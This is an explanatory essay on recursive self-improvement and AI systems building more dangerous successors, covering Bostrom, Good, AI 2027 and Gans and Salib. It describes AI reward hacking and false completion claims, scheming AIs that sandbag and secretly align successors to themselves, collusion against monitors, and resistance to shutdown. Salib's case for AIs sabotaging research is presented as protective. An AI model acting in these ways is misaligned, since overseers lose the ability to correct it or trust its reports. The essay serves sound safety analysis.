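# Recursive self-improvement and the first dangerous AI: systems that build more dangerous systems

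## From the paperclip maximiser to AI that builds AI

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) happens when an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps make a better AI system, which then does the same. The system that does the design work is the predecessor, and the resulting system is the successor. They can be two separate models, or one program before and after it changes its own code. If each round of improvement comes faster than the last, capability could rise very far in a short time, which writers on the subject call an intelligence explosion. For most of the idea's history, the people who worked on it were statisticians, philosophers and a few computer scientists, and they had no machine that could do any of the work. AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, though the work still requires people.

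In a more famous picture of AI catastrophe, a single machine pursues a single bad goal at the world's expense. Many of the same writers developed both this idea and the idea of AI that builds more dangerous AI, sometimes in the same texts, and the two are easy to confuse.

### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip example comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and considered what goals it might have. He first used paperclips to warn against assuming that an artificial mind must have human-like motives. A superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to alter that goal. Later, in a list of ways a project could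 go wrong, he described a well-meaning team that makes a big mistake in designing the goal system. The resulting machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

The machine in this story follows its goal system, and people die as a side effect, though nobody is malicious. The example illustrates that a system skilled at reaching goals could have any goals, so great intelligence does not guarantee humane ones.

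An optimiser is a system that reliably chooses whatever actions best serve one stable goal. A misaligned system is one whose goals or dispositions differ from those its developers intended. The paperclip maximiser is an extreme example of both, but a system can have one property without the other. For example, a chatbot that flatters some users and misleads others, with no overall aim, is misaligned but not much of an optimiser.

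The story needs several assumptions, and Bostrom was fairly open about them. It assumes a single agent, because he thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rivals, and could bring about almost any outcome and block anyone who interfered. It also assumes one fixed goal. Bostrom argued that an agent whose top goal is X will not rationally turn itself into one that wants Y if it thinks the change would make X less likely, because it judges the change by its current goal. He used this argument mainly to reassure readers that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not choose to stop being friendly, but it applies equally to one that starts out wanting paperclips. He noted that humans may have no identifiable top goal, and limited the argument to machines with a definite, explicitly stated goal structure. This is a demanding condition that the systems companies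 build today do not obviously meet.

Finally, the machine is already enormously capable when the story begins. Bostrom discussed separately how AI might reach that point, and suggested that it might go from roughly human-level to superintelligent in days rather than years. He still thought that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, would probably minimise the overall risk, since it could help against other dangers.

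There is some dispute about the example's origin and meaning. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a wiki entry on an online forum about rationality and AI risk, traces it to a mailing-list post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has since described a different lesson. Bostrom's designers specify the wrong goal, but in Yudkowsky's version they may specify a sensible one and the AI's internal processes still converge on another that looks completely arbitrary from outside. Yudkowsky's version fits present-day AI better, because developers do not directly program a model's goals.

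### Machines that design machines

The idea that machines might build better machines is older than either version. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who began studying how one automaton could construct another in the late 1940s. He supposed that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones, in a process that can become explosive.

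In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1951) guessed that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to his superior when it could do its own programming. Good (1959) described the full sequence in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. People design a good enough machine and put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" follows that ends in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

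Good (1965) gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good only implies the repetition that makes it an explosion: one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

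Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who analysed self-improving AI in 2007, granted for the sake of argument that humans could eventually build an artificial mind equal to their own. That mind could then build another equal mind, but it does not follow that either could improve without limit. Good's machine starts well above the human level, so this objection does not strictly apply to it, but his argument still has a gap. Each successor could beat its predecessor by half the margin of the previous round, and the series would then level off not far above where it began. Good's premises establish that a better machine is possible, but not how large each step would be or how long it would take.

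Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks like a good guess now. He also expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he saw that people would then no longer know how the machines were designed, asking, "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

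Yudkowsky called the builder a seed AI, meaning a program that people design to improve itself, so that it can rework its own architecture and progress from modest to great ability. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that once an AI has any intelligence, however primitive, it can use that intelligence to build more.

### Self-improvement as the road to the maximiser

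In this older literature, seed AI and the all-powerful single agent are part of the same scenario. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) takes as its default case a single seed AI that improves itself into a superintelligence and gains, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. The book also mentions an AI that is asked to solve a famous mathematical problem and converts the whole solar system into computing hardware, much like the paperclip maximiser in Bostrom's paper two years later. Bostrom expected superintelligence to lead to more advanced superintelligence, through better hardware and changes to its own source code. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) still saw the danger in the intelligence explosion itself, which could destroy everything people value if nobody controlled it.

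The thesis of instrumental convergence connects the two ideas. According to this thesis, most final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources, self-preservation and greater ability. In LessWrong's explanation of the example, the paperclip maximiser increases its intelligence not for its own sake but because a more intelligent machine will make more paperclips, and it keeps its goal unchanged for the same reason. The thesis describes tendencies, and writers who rely on it now usually qualify it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that more resources or continued operation could become useful to a system that isn't hostile, but add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power.

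In the joined story, the builder and the destroyer are the same agent, and its goal stays the same as it improves itself. Self-improvement only explains how the agent got so strong. Yudkowsky did not think that the goal would be preserved automatically. He told designers to assume that an AI's friendliness would have to survive drastic changes in its architecture, and he doubted whether anything they put into a sufficiently stupid first system could last through repeated self-improvement. He also told them to assume that a self-modifying system with no general intelligence could start an open-ended build-up. These worries suggest a second story, in which a limited and fairly harmless system begins a process that causes its harmlessness to be lost.

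### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

At least three different things go by this name, and arguments about one often fail for another.

Writers in the seed-AI tradition imagined a program that rewrites itself. The strictest version is the Gödel machine of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, an agent that may change any part of its own code once it has proved the change beneficial. Practical systems cannot meet that standard, and Zhang and colleagues find that developers have replaced proof with statistical estimates and benchmark scores. Some present-day systems revise their own instructions. Others build up a memory or a library of skills, adjust the numerical weights inside the model, or rewrite the ordinary software that surrounds the model and gives it tools. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015)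 distinguished programs that get better at a task within a fixed framework, where returns diminish, from programs that get better at improving. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the second, stronger form.

RSI can also mean that one model trains a new model. In *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, an October 2026 interview in the Harvard Gazette, Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, compares the models to parent and child. People ask a current AI to create a better one, then ask the child to create its own child, and so on. He adds that someone has to decide what counts as "better", which Good's argument doesn't address, and that people might ask each new AI to refine that definition too. The AI could then be quite unlike the original after a few generations.

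A laboratory of people and AI systems can also speed up its own work. A model helps write the software for a training run, the engineers finish sooner, and the resulting model is a better programmer than the last. This loop can run for years with people involved in every important decision and no machine designing another on its own. Parts of it already exist. Ord's examples include AI systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of the computation in such networks.

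Current developers tend to define recursive self-improvement as a model building its successor. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", as quoted in the Harvard Gazette. The companies actually run the laboratory loop, though Ord notes that they increasingly talk of handing over more of the design work. He deliberately uses the term broadly, to cover everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. That breadth is sensible because this kind of handover is gradual, and there may be no particular day on which the model takes over the building of its successor from the laboratory.

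### How a model is made

Designing a successor consists of fairly ordinary work. A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, developers feed it enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to make it better at predicting the next fragment. This stage uses vast amounts of compute (computing hardware and time) and produces a model with broad knowledge but little tendency to be helpful.

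Reinforcement learning comes later, usually after some training on examples of good answers. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a set of automatic tests or another AI model, and it can be wrong. If it gives high marks to code that passes the tests without solving the problem, the model may learn to write such code, which researchers call reward hacking.

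Developers evaluate a model during and after training. They test what it can do, whether it behaves as they intended and whether it would help someone do serious harm. They use the results to decide whether to release it, train it further or restrict it.

An AI system that designs a successor does some or all of the work of selecting and cleaning the training text, proposing changes to the network, running small experiments to see which changes are worth a large run, writing the reinforcement-learning tasks, building the graders, and testing the finished model. None of these jobs involves typing in a top goal of the kind Bostrom's argument requires. The successor's dispositions result from thousands of choices about data, tasks and scores, so whoever makes those choices shapes its dispositions, knowingly or not. A predecessor with no goal beyond finishing the job could write a careless grader,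 just as a tired engineer could, and the successor trained with that grader might be far more capable than its predecessor.

The worry about AI that builds AI differs from the worry about the paperclip maximiser. On this view, the first dangerous AI system may do its harm by designing a more capable successor that is itself dangerous, whether or not the first system has bad goals of its own.

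## The argument that the first dangerous system is one that builds others

AI systems can already do harm. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), calls the risk to cybersecurity undeniable after a number of hacking incidents. In this section, "the first dangerous AI" therefore means the first system to set off a catastrophe that people cannot reverse, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of control over their own future. The argument is that this system will probably do its harm through a successor it builds.

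The argument has four premises:

1. Companies automate AI research early, because the work is digital, easy to check and profitable.
2. AI systems gain the skill to build a stronger system before they gain the skill to overpower humanity directly.
3. A system's good goals do not pass to its successors automatically.
4. Human checking weakens as AI does more of the work.

If all four premises hold, a company will at some point have a system that is too weak to seize power but strong enough to build one that could. Nothing in the building process would guarantee that the stronger system had acceptable goals, and the staff would be poorly placed to notice if it didn't. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the whole pathway, which matters here because some of the premises have much more evidence than others.

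### Automating AI research early

Most experiments in AI research consist of running a program and reading a score, so a model with access to computers can do them without a physical laboratory. As a simple test, Conitzer, acting as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch in whatever computing environment it had. The system did this from a single prompt with almost no detail. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many, apparently with some success. The resulting model was poor, as he expected, because quality depends heavily on scale and an ordinary user gets little compute. His test shows that current AI can carry out the steps of building a model, but not that it can find the ideas needed to build one better than itself.

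Much of the work is also easy to check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that research on capabilities has a tight feedback loop. Researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Research on alignment, meaning giving a system the goals its developers intend, has no such loop, because nobody can safely put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and have to judge how much the results mean. So the AI research that is easy to check, and therefore a candidate for early automation, is mostly the research that makes systems stronger. Ord likewise expects RSI to speed up capabilities relative to safety research and to companies' own deliberation.

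As for profit, investors are already funding attempts to build self-improving AI. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million and that Inherent, founded by former DeepMind researchers, raised $50 million.

AI research is already partly automated. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that several leading laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code. No disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities, and that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least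 one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, thinks it more likely than not (at least 60%) that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement will exist by the end of 2028. The premise can hold even if his forecast is wrong, because it is only that AI research will be among the first kinds of skilled work that AI takes over. That is already close to true for the programming involved.

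### Building before overpowering

Nobody has observed an AI system that can overpower humanity or one that can build a much stronger successor on its own, so the case for this premise rests on comparing the two tasks. When a system designs a successor, the company's staff supply the chips and data and let it try again if an experiment fails. A system that tries to seize power faces people who resist, and a single failed attempt may get it shut down. Companies also train models to be good at AI research, while no company trains them to seize power.

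*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a month-by-month story that follows this order. A fictional company, OpenBrain, focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. In March 2027 it has a system that can do the job of the best human programmer in AI research. By August it has one that can do every intellectual task in AI research, and by December one that is far better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought events in 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster, and in July 2025 they pushed their median date for the programming milestone back by a year and a half.

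Even in the story, only a few months separate AI that can build more dangerous systems from AI that can overpower people, and the skills overlap. The training that teaches OpenBrain's Agent-1 to write code also makes it a good hacker. Well before any AI in the story can do AI research better than people, the safety team finds that Agent-1's successor, Agent-2, might be able to break into outside servers, copy itself there and avoid detection.

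It is also unclear how much stronger each successor would be. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus on whether AI progress would accelerate or plateau as AI does more of the research. It also warns that extreme outcomes may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. If the gains taper off, AI could do all of the research without ever producing a system that could overpower anyone. The claimed order is plausible, but it has less direct evidence than any other part of the argument.

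### Good goals do not copy themselves

Bostrom argues that an agent will want to keep its goals, but its successors may not share them, because the agent might try to pass them on through training and fail. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that theorists have proved results about goal preservation only for idealised agents and under certain conditions. Once a system changes the process that selects later successors, developers must recheck any guarantee they established for the old process. The survey also cites experiments in which alignment-related results shifted over a few successive updates.

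The word "automatically" limits the premise. If a company makes a successor by training the predecessor a little further, most of the predecessor's character may remain, and experiments can measure how much carries over from one model to another.

### Why human checking weakens

Bowkis and colleagues describe how the division of labour between people and AI agents might change. At first, the agents run experiments and build tests while people choose the direction and interpret the results. Later, the agents propose new methods and new measures of success, and they increasingly write the overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next system is to be safe. By then, the human researchers are more like a funding body reading reports from the projects it funds.

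People in that position tend to defer. Conitzer asks whether a judge deciding on bail will ever go against an opaque program that has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, he argues, people will find it hard to push back against a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable one. The volume of work makes this worse. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to double-check what one system, Agent-3, does in a day.

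AI can help with the checking too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that retrain another model to reduce known faults. They can try hundreds of ideas, because each training run takes about half an hour on a single chip. The method is strongest on problems people already understand. If a fault is new, or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built a test for it, the agents have no score to improve. Conitzer doubts that anyone can hand the whole task over. In his view, building the AI that will do all future alignment research is the last piece of human alignment work, and whoever does it has to get it right.

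### An honest predecessor that makes a mistake

A predecessor could lead to disaster in at least four ways. They differ greatly in what goals the predecessor must have, and one requires no bad goal.

Bowkis and colleagues set aside deliberate sabotage and consider agents that aren't scheming, meaning they aren't pursuing hidden aims. In their scenario, a company uses many copies of Agent N, along with its own staff, to work out how to align Agent N+1 and to estimate whether it is a schemer. If the estimate is reassuring enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

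Suppose Agent N produces ten studies of its successor, and each has a one-in-two chance of missing a schemer. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss is less than one in a thousand. But the studies may share an assumption about how models behave. If that assumption is wrong, they could all fail together, which puts the chance of a false all-clear closer to one in two. Agent N could do every study competently and report each result truthfully, and still give the company far too low an estimate of the risk.

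Some mistakes would be ones that a human researcher is unlikely to make and a human reviewer might not think to look for. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts the word "scheming" in a test file's name, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. If people train agents by rewarding research that looks right to them, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people are bad at spotting.

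Human scientists make mistakes too, and other scientists usually find them through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this correction may come too late, because the experiment that exposes the error could be the release of the dangerous system. Their reply is convincing only if the first failure is very large, since people can learn from early misaligned successors if the damage they do is small and visible. Ord worries that RSI would remove this chance by creating bigger jumps between one model and the next.

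This route requires nothing bad of the predecessor, but the successor must still be dangerous. In the version by Bowkis and colleagues, the successor is a schemer, so anyone who doubts that training would ever produce a schemer will also doubt that version. But Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a badly specified objective, or behaviour that carries over unexpectedly to new situations, could be enough to make the successor dangerous.

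### A predecessor that games the tests

The reward-hacking route requires a predecessor that habitually pursues high scores. It does not require the predecessor to have a long-term plan or any preference about its successor's goals.

A company might ask its best model to make the next one more honest and measure progress with a set of honesty tests. The model could train its successor to recognise such tests and answer them well without changing how it behaves elsewhere. The scores would rise and the company would move on, even though the model had treated alignment like any other scored task and optimised for the score.

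Current models cheat often enough to make this realistic. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers themselves. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and people now catch many such errors fairly easily. But nobody knows whether a given alignment task is possible, and alignment work is far harder to check than code.

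Agent-3 in *AI 2027* is roughly this kind of system. It isn't plotting against OpenBrain, but it does what looks good to the company instead of what is good, and it sometimes uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. OpenBrain assigns it to align Agent-4. Agent-3 makes some effort but fails for much the same reasons as the human staff did. It can't reliably tell success from failure, and the people in charge are reluctant to give up performance for safety.

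### A schemer that designs its own heir

The scheming route requires much more of the predecessor, which must have aims beyond its current task, understand that its developers would object to them, hide them, and care what the next system does. It must also know how to give another system the goals it chooses, which human researchers do not yet know how to do reliably. Ord notes that if one system managed all this, it could deliberately corrupt every system after it.

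*AI 2027* contains the best-known worked example of this argument. It is fiction written as a forecast, so it shows how the steps could fit together but is not evidence that they will. The story has two endings, and the plot in which an AI builds its successor plays out in full in the one where the race continues.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 appears in September 2027. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Training rewarded it mainly for succeeding at hard tasks, and its overseers could verify its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. It ends up with muddled drives, which AI 2027 summarises as a wish to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It does not try to escape from the company's computers, because OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5 if it keeps looking trustworthy.

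Agent-4 therefore does most of its work properly. It holds back on the small part of alignment research that might expose it, and plans to align Agent-5 to itself while making Agent-5 appear to follow the company's rules. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, notices that when testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do them badly. Other probes suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and takeover. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

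Agent-4 now has its own alignment problem. It can't easily tell which of its conflicting drives are its real goals, so it postpones the question and builds Agent-5 solely to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain still uses its older models as monitors, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5. Agent-5 then gains influence through ordinary office politics and lobbying. By mid-2028, it controls the company's computing power, and officials nearly always accept its advice.

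The story eventually arrives at something close to the paperclip maximiser in Agent-5, a ruthlessly efficient system with one goal. But the system that built Agent-5 had a messy mix of competing habits, and Agent-3, which came before that, wasn't hostile to anyone.

The plot depends on several debatable choices, including giving one company a clear lead over its American rivals. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only one month behind. That might make it harder for one company's AI to take control of everything, but it would also leave each company less time to stop and investigate.

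### An obedient predecessor with a bad master

A predecessor could also make the next system dangerous by doing exactly what someone tells it. An executive, an employee or an intruder who wants secret control over the next system could instruct the research agents to give it a hidden loyalty. The harmful intention would be that person's, and the agents would need no goal beyond following instructions.

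Human staff provide some protection today, because such a plot would need several engineers, any of whom might refuse or tell someone. That protection weakens as obedient AI takes over the engineers' work. Sarma and colleagues note that research agents inside a laboratory have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models, and that anyone who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, adds that an attacker's changes could grow over successive rounds of improvement and reach later models after the attacker has gone.

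Work that makes a model more obedient can also make it easier to have that model plant a hidden loyalty in its successor. A model that refused or reported the request would block this route, but developers would then have to trust it to decide when to disobey, and it could also disobey them.

### Goal loss over ten generations

A small chance of losing the intended goals at each step can add up. Suppose that the first system has the goals its developers intended, and that each new generation keeps them with probability 0.95, independently of what happened before. The chance that they survive ten generations is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

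0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A process that works 19 times out of 20 at each step leaves about a 40% chance that the goals are lost along the way. If the first system has only a 90% chance of having the right goals, the chance that the last system has them falls from about 60% to about 54%.

Clark makes a similar calculation for a more accurate alignment technique. The technology news site The Decoder reports that his example starts at 99.9% accuracy, which falls to roughly 95% after 50 generations and around 60% after 500. How long 500 generations would take depends on what counts as a generation. Companies release major models a few times a year, but Agent-2 in *AI 2027* gets new weights every day, and at that rate 500 generations would take less than 17 months. Each daily update is a much smaller change than a whole new model, though, and should carry less risk.

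The independent figure of 0.60 is an illustration and depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, "repair" means that someone finds the fault and restores the intended goals before the successor starts work.

| Assumption about each of the ten handovers | Chance that the intended goals survive |
|---|---|
| 5% loss each time, independent, no repair | 0.60 |
| Checks repair half of the losses | 0.78 |
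| Checks repair four-fifths of the losses | 0.90 |
| Checks repair four-fifths at the first five handovers and none after that | 0.74 |
| A 5% chance of one flaw that ruins the first handover, and no other risk | 0.95 |

Repair works well as long as it continues, but the fourth row shows how much worse the results get if human checking fades as AI does more of the work. Late repair may also fail, because a successor already at work with the wrong goals may resist it or build the next system before anyone notices.

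Correlated errors can help or hurt. In the last row, the same method either works every time or fails at the first step, so the whole chain is as safe as its first step. A run of good results would then be evidence that the method is sound. That evidence would be much weaker if the flaw appears only in very capable systems, because nine successes with weaker models would be little reason to expect a tenth with a stronger one.

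The harmful correlation is between the system that does the work and the system that checks it. Suppose checks normally repair four-fifths of losses, but half of all losses come from a blind spot that the builder and checker share, so the checks miss them. The chance of survival then drops from 0.90 to 0.74. A company that uses copies of one model for both jobs should expect some overlap, because the copies share weights and training data. Checks probably repair most losses from known faults and miss those from unfamiliar ones.

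### Might takeover come first?

LessWrong user KvmanThinking (2025) objects in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* that direct takeover would come before self-improvement. An AI that changes its own weights risks ending up with goals it would now reject. To become more capable and keep its values, it would have to understand its own mind extremely well, and on this view an AI clever enough to do that could take over the world without improving itself.

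*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells a fictional story of takeover by an AI called Sable. Josh Snider, who answered KvmanThinking's question, reads the story as support for the objection, because Sable becomes dangerously capable before it has solved its own alignment problem. The order is reversed in the story of Agent-4 and Agent-5, which is also fictional. Conitzer mentions that Sable's thoughts drift into something like a different language, which gets them past safeguards that look for bad thoughts, while the actions it takes to seize power are fairly mundane.

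The objection is a strong one against the scheming route. Agent-4 has to solve a problem that nobody at OpenBrain has been able to solve, and *AI 2027* largely assumes that it can. An AI that knew it couldn't might prefer to act for itself before its makers replaced it. But an AI that could take over might still choose to wait. In the scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup in late 2027, but it waits because people might still be able to switch it off.

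The objection is much weaker against the other routes, since they do not need a predecessor that preserves its values. An honest system that makes mistakes, one that chases test scores, or one that follows a corrupt instruction may never have considered what it wants its successor to want. A commenter in the thread, faul_sname, compares this with present-day AI agents, which will make a piece of AI software run faster when asked and are very unlikely to ask whether it will help train a rival. He adds that if 99 agents out of 100 refused to build a stronger successor, the remaining one would build it. KvmanThinking replies that any agent with goals will care about keeping them. Their disagreement depends on whether such systems have stable goals at all.

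Snider agrees with the objection but doesn't find it comforting. If models become able to improve AI, he says, their makers will have them do it. A model doesn't need its own motive for building a successor, because the company can supply one. So the objection shows that a deliberate takeover could come before a deliberate handover of goals, but it doesn't settle whether either would come before an accident.

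### What tests for direct harm would miss

Many safety tests check whether a model can itself do dangerous things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into a computer network or copying itself to another machine. A model that would build a dangerous successor by mistake could pass all of these tests without cheating, because it can't do those things well enough to be dangerous. Its results would be very little evidence of whether the successor is safe.

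Tests before public release may also come too late. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as external only. The institute doesn't know about models that are already doing research inside the company. If the danger comes from a model building its successors, the model needs to be tested before it begins that work.

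The tests would need to cover the research an AI does as well as the model itself. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of research papers and another team, with help from AI, tries to find them. They also suggest having agents continue research projects that people have already finished, where the right answer is known but wasn't part of the agent's training. Those exercises would measure whether people can catch bad safety research, which tests of hacking or weapons knowledge do not measure.

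Each successor would then need a new examination, preferably by people and systems that don't share its predecessor's blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues add that if the successor will do alignment research itself, the assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to decide about the next system, even when the successor is unlikely to be scheming.

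## Arguments over who would choose to build a stronger AI

A misaligned AI that built a stronger successor would also face an alignment problem. If it failed to pass on its goals, the successor could take its resources or shut it down, so an AI that understood this might refuse to build anything stronger than itself. An economist and a law professor have each used this idea to argue that catastrophe through self-improvement is less likely than the classic arguments suggest.

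### A paperclip AI that leaves its offspring switched off

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, put the paperclip maximiser into an economic model where each agent has a strength and can seize everything that belongs to anyone weaker, at no cost. Human strengths run from 0 to 1. If an AI is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources, it ends up with everything.

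Gans supposes that a new AI begins with a strength of zero and has to spend resources to gain more. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps going until nobody can resist it. To start with nothing, it must also be able to exploit the weakest people without spending resources, perhaps through persuasion.

Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power at the fastest rate takes a specialist in gaining power. Whoever switches on such a specialist has a control problem if three things are true:

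- The new AI wants something different from its maker.
- It has a use for more resources than its maker and everyone weaker hold between them.
- It is stronger than its maker.

A person who switches on a paperclip AI could face this problem, and so could a paperclip AI that switches on a power-seeking offspring. The offspring would use everything it seized to gain more power, leaving its maker with no paperclips. If the paperclip AI leaves the offspring off, it can at least make some. It would still switch on research AIs, for example to find out how to turn wood into usable metal, because it can withhold resources from an AI that has no power. Those research AIs would have the same reason to leave a power-seeker off. Gans concludes that such AIs would get their resources through voluntary trade and leave people no worse off.

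He considers whether the paperclip AI could give its offspring the goal of gathering power and then handing it over, but answers that the offspring could never be quite certain its job was done. Because it couldn't undo being switched off, it would stay on and keep gathering power just in case. He leaves open the possibility that an AI could improve as a single system and hold itself to its original goals. It would then need no offspring, and the catastrophe would be possible again.

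Gans's model is least convincing about research AIs, because it treats research and power as separate specialties. AI research may produce a stronger general-purpose system, and the skills needed for research and for gaining power can overlap, as they do for Agent-1 in *AI 2027*. The paperclip AI in Gans's model would readily switch on a research AI, so his result does not rule out that the research AI would build something powerful by accident.

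### Why an AI might fear its own successor

Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) without Gans's assumption about specialists. He takes the usual case for AI risk, including instrumental convergence, as given. That case applies whether the builder is a person or a machine. Salib notes that readers can take his talk of an AI's fears and reasons as metaphor, since the system only has to act as if it had them.

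An AI that copies its goal into its successor can still end up competing with it. Suppose developers trained an AI by rewarding it for making paperclips, and that AI then trained a stronger one with the same reward. If the reward counts only the paperclips each system makes itself, the two AIs would compete for steel.

The two systems could instead share a single running total. That removes the competition, but training may not instil the goal that the reward measures. The first AI may have come to value bending metal into paperclip shapes, because bending earned the reward. Its successor might discover that casting is quicker and come to value casting. The successor would then make more paperclips, but it would cast the metal that the first AI wanted to bend.

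Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and they have produced it in small experiments. Salib describes one in which developers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so the AI needed every key to earn the most reward. When the developers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. An AI that wanted to pass on its real goals would first have to find them among billions of parameters, and human researchers don't know how to do that.

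Whether an AI would hold back from building a stronger AI depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, seeing the danger in doing so, and aligning the improved system. Salib thinks that seeing the danger is easiest and alignment is hardest. Most people can follow a film about machines that turn on their makers, few can advance machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that gained the abilities in that order would understand the risk before it could build a stronger AI, and would wait until it had solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment first.

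An AI that could align its successors before it could improve itself would have no reason to delay self-improvement. Salib replies that an AI is likely to solve alignment first only if alignment is easier than improving AI, in which case people will probably solve it soon too.

His evidence from AI systems is already old. He observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could explain the risk but did not seem very good at machine-learning research. AI systems now do much of the laboratories' programming because companies tell them to, so this work is not evidence for or against a prediction about what they would choose for themselves.

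Salib goes further and suggests that a few AIs might stop people from building better ones. They could corrupt research data, add bugs, damage hardware or produce false results that lead researchers into dead ends. Besides fearing a stronger system, they would have reason to expect people to stop running them once a better one existed. Salib presents this sabotage as a way AI might save people from themselves, but a developer who caught a model doing it would call it a serious alignment failure and probably retrain the model.

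### Why an agent struggles to prove its successor safe

Some mathematical work on this problem assumes a much better-placed agent, one that knows exactly what its goal is, writes its successor's code itself and makes no reasoning errors. Even this agent has trouble proving that its successor is safe.

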